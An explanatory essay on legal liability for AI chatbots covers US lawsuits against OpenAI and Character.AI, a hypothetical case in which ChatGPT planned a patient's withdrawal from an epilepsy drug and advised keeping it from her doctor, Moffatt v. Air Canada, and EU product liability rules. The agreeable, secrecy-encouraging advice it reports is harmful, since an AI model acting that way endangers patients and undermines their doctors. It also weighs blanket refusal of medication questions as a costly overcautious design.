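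A plan for stopping a drug consists of words, like the book, but it also tells one person what to do and when, like the chart, and she may follow it step by step. Unlike either, it was not written by an independent author. OpenAI trained the model, chose how agreeable it should be, and decided what it would refuse.

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A widow in that litigation has also had to argue that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company.

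In 2025 another federal judge in Florida took a middle position. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product where they concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The two sides later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

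This distinction explains why plaintiffs now focus on how ChatGPT works rather than on what it said. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports that the teenager's parents blame features such as the chatbot's memory for personal details and its confident manner. Wan's parents could likewise argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be too agreeable, a tendency researchers have since measured in many models. If their complaint were about only one wrong sentence, their case would look more like the mushroom case.

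If ChatGPT is a product, a California court could find its design defective either because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the parents showed that the design had caused their daughter's death, OpenAI would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. That would help the parents considerably, because the company has most of the evidence.

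### Did the advice cause her death?

The parents have to prove that ChatGPT's advice led Wan to stop taking the drug and that stopping caused her death. Wan had her own reasons for wanting to stop, so OpenAI could argue that she would have done so anyway. Her 158 expressions of concern show that she knew there was a risk, which helps OpenAI, but they also suggest that she kept hesitating and might have changed her mind if ChatGPT had told her to call her neurologist.

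The medical link is also disputable, because SUDEP sometimes kills people who take their medicine. The low drug level confirms that she had reduced the dose but doesn't prove that this killed her. Experts will probably have to compare risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that of a million patients like her, 20 would die this way in a given month on the drug and 100 after stopping it. Then 80 of the 100 deaths after stopping would not have happened otherwise, so the chance that stopping caused any one of them is 80%. If the figures were 20 and 30, the chance would be only 33%. A civil court has to decide whether something is more likely than not, so the parents would succeed on this point at 80%. At 33% they would fail unless they had other evidence, such as the symptoms she described.

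Those messages may be the best evidence either side has, because they record Wan's symptoms, her doubts and the replies, mostly with dates. A patient who follows a friend's bad advice rarely has such a record.

### Disclaimers and the user's own choices

OpenAI can point out that it tells people not to treat ChatGPT as a doctor. The law firm Robinson & Cole's *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk* concludes that such a disclaimer may matter but does not resolve every question about design, warnings or foreseeable risks. The disclaimer matters most to the claim that the company failed to warn. But a warning does not fix a dangerous design, and American courts generally don't let a seller avoid responsibility for physical injury with a disclaimer.

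A general disclaimer can also conflict with the chatbot's specific advice. If a screen shows a daily dose in milligrams and "not a substitute for medical care" at the bottom, the user has to decide which to believe. A warning in the reply itself, such as "stopping this drug can kill you, so call your neurologist today", would have been much harder to ignore. The parents think no warning is enough and want prescription advice to be off-limits.

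When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025, the company denied responsibility and attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Wan's use would be hard to call unforeseeable, because OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and the company launched ChatGPT Health in the same month that she began reducing her dose.

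A more promising argument is that Wan shared the responsibility. She was an adult who had lived with epilepsy for over half her life, and she refused the blood test. Californian juries can divide responsibility by percentage, including in product liability cases. If a jury put the loss at $3 million and held her 30% responsible, the company would pay $2.1 million. Her parents can answer that a chatbot that advises a patient to keep a plan secret is partly responsible for her secrecy. A human adviser who had given the same advice could hardly blame her for not consulting her doctor.

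### Air Canada's chatbot

These questions can be simple when a company's chatbot gives information about the company's own service, as a smaller case shows. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give refunds after the journey. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, but the airline turned him down.

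In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

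The tribunal held the airline responsible without needing to know how the chatbot worked or whether it meant well. Hatherley's point that nobody can blame software therefore did not affect the result. California has since passed a law with a similar effect. From January 2026, a company that develops or uses an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

But *Moffatt* is weak support for the Wan case. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, the chatbot was describing its owner's own policy, and its error was easy to confirm by reading that policy. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Someone who gets pension advice from a general-purpose chatbot has not used it to buy anything from the pension company, and may have no policy to compare the answer with.

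### The European Union's new rules

European law will soon be clearer than American law about whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Claimants don't have to show that the maker was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, claimants can seek compensation from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. A company cannot use a disclaimer or its terms and conditions to exclude this liability, but a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

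Suppose a patient in Lyon dies in 2027 after a new chatbot helps her stop her epilepsy drug. Her family must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove:

- Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, subject to protection for trade secrets.
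- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. It must also do so if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has excluded that defence.

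Treating software as a product does not fully settle whether a chatbot's answer is one. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so product liability does not cover the content of an e-book, for example. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a case much like the one about mushrooms. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to relieve rheumatism, when its columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction and sued. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company might rely on this case. The family in Lyon could reply that the newspaper only printed its columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot generated the plan, so a dangerous plan is evidence that the software is unsafe.

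Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. If a country is late, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the country's courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Its important limit for finance is that it excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any of these harms. If a chatbot persuades a saver in Munich to put €80,000 into an unsuitable fund and he loses half of it, the directive does not cover his loss. American product liability has a similar limit.

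In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped him. It would have made it easier to sue over AI under each country's ordinary rules on fault, partly by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The saver therefore depends on German law, which rarely compensates pure economic loss unless the two sides had a contract or the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like him. French courts are more willing to compensate such losses, so unless the chatbot comes from a regulated firm, compensation for bad financial advice may depend on the country.

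### When a doctor comes between the AI and the patient

If a doctor uses an AI system's recommendation and the patient is harmed, any lawsuit will usually be against the doctor or the hospital. Malpractice law has no special rule for AI, so the court applies the ordinary standard of care and treats the recommendation as one of the facts the doctor should have taken into account.

Suppose an AI system recommends half the usual dose of a blood thinner for an elderly man. If his doctor follows the recommendation and he has a stroke, she may be liable for departing from normal practice without a good reason, and the AI's recommendation does not count as one. If she ignores it, gives the usual dose and he bleeds, she is probably not liable, even though the AI was right. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this gives doctors an incentive to use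 AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. They would then lose the benefit of a system that can identify patients who need an unusual dose. This should change if using such a system becomes part of normal practice, since a doctor could then be negligent for ignoring it.

Jurors may already judge doctors differently from how the formal rule suggests. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected AI advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge doctors who rejected the advice any less harshly than those who accepted it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 73% of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist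 missed a brain bleed that AI had detected, compared with 56% when no AI was involved.

In Penda's Kenyan clinics, clinicians often didn't act on good alerts. An American doctor who did the same would leave a record that a patient's lawyer could use, so she has a reason to read her alerts carefully. She also has a reason to accept alerts she thinks are wrong, because a mistake may be easier to defend if she was following the AI's advice. Liability could therefore worsen automation bias even as it makes doctors pay attention.

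### When does a precaution pay?

Compensation is only one purpose of these suits. Benjamin Schenck, a lawyer for Wan's parents, told the broadcaster KIRO 7 that they intend to "create a cost" for people who don't put safety first. The American judge Learned Hand gave the standard formula for this idea in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Its owner should have taken a precaution, he reasoned, if the burden of taking it (*B*) was less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

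*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year about stopping a prescribed drug. One in 50,000 leads to a serious injury, and each injury causes a loss of $400,000, so the 20 injuries a year cause $8 million in losses. For $2 million a year, the company could add a safeguard that detects these conversations, refuses to write a schedule for stopping the drug and connects the user to a pharmacist. This would prevent 15 of the injuries and $6 million of the losses. The safeguard is clearly worth having, and a company that had to pay for the injuries would save $4 million a year by adopting it, even if nobody there cared about the patients.

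The calculation changes if most injured users never get compensation. Some won't realise that the advice was wrong, others will have deleted the conversation, and others can't afford a lawyer. If only one in five succeeds, the safeguard saves the company $1.2 million in compensation but still costs $2 million, so a company that cares only about money will leave it out. Courts could correct this by making the company pay five times the loss in the cases it does lose, which is an economic argument for the punitive damages that Wan's parents want. But American courts award punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, and nobody knows how many injured users never sue.

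### Can liability replace conscience?

In this example, liability can persuade the company to pay for a safeguard when conscience might not. A product manager may be sorry about the injuries and still be unable to persuade her employer to spend $2 million. She will find it easier if she can show that the safeguard saves $6 million. Lo's remark that a duty without penalties is ineffective applies best to companies like this one, whose staff may be decent but have to justify their budget.

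To prevent harm, the threat of a lawsuit also has to influence the company before the harm occurs. A lawsuit over a death can protect only future patients, and even that takes years. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o eight months before Wan's parents sued. A decent person reading the messages, whether or not they worked at OpenAI, would have told her to call her doctor without waiting for a legal precedent. Presumably no one at OpenAI was reading them, and liability gives the company a reason to ensure that someone or something does.

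Small losses rarely lead to lawsuits. Moffatt could sue over a few hundred dollars because the tribunal was cheap and he had a screenshot. If a chatbot steers a million savers into a fund that costs each of them $30 a year too much, they lose $30 million a year in total, but no saver has a reason to sue alone, and most will never notice. Class actions can combine such claims, and public officials can act without waiting for a victim to come forward. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. But somebody still has to discover the pattern, which requires comparing the advice given to many clients.

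Liability doesn't remove the need for moral judgement either. Learned Hand's formula requires a figure for *L*, and no market sets the value of a 31-year-old's life or of a patient's independence. Jurors also have to decide what was reasonable after the event, knowing the whole story. A company that wants to avoid losing in court has to predict what jurors will think is right, and its staff will do this better if they understand why people would object.

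Too much liability can also make a chatbot less useful. Suppose the company earns $3 million a year from those million conversations, while users get $10 million in benefits, for example by learning that a side effect is harmless or that they must not stop a drug suddenly. If the company had to pay for every injury, the safeguard and the five remaining injuries would cost it $4 million a year, so it would do better to refuse all such questions and give up the $3 million. Its users would then lose benefits worth more than the harm from all 20 injuries. Under a negligence rule, a company that adopted the safeguard would not have to pay for the remaining five injuries, so it would keep answering, and those five patients would bear their own losses. Product liability falls somewhere between these rules, because the injured person must still prove a defect.

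Banning all prescription advice, as Wan's parents want, would have a similar drawback. It might have saved their daughter, but it might also stop a chatbot from telling a man who missed his evening tablet whether to take two in the morning, when his pharmacy is closed and a double dose could hurt him. A narrower order could bar ChatGPT from planning a patient's withdrawal from a prescribed drug or advising the patient to hide the withdrawal from a doctor. It could also require ChatGPT to direct anyone who reports seizures to emergency care, though this would depend on the model recognising a seizure when a patient describes it as losing an hour.
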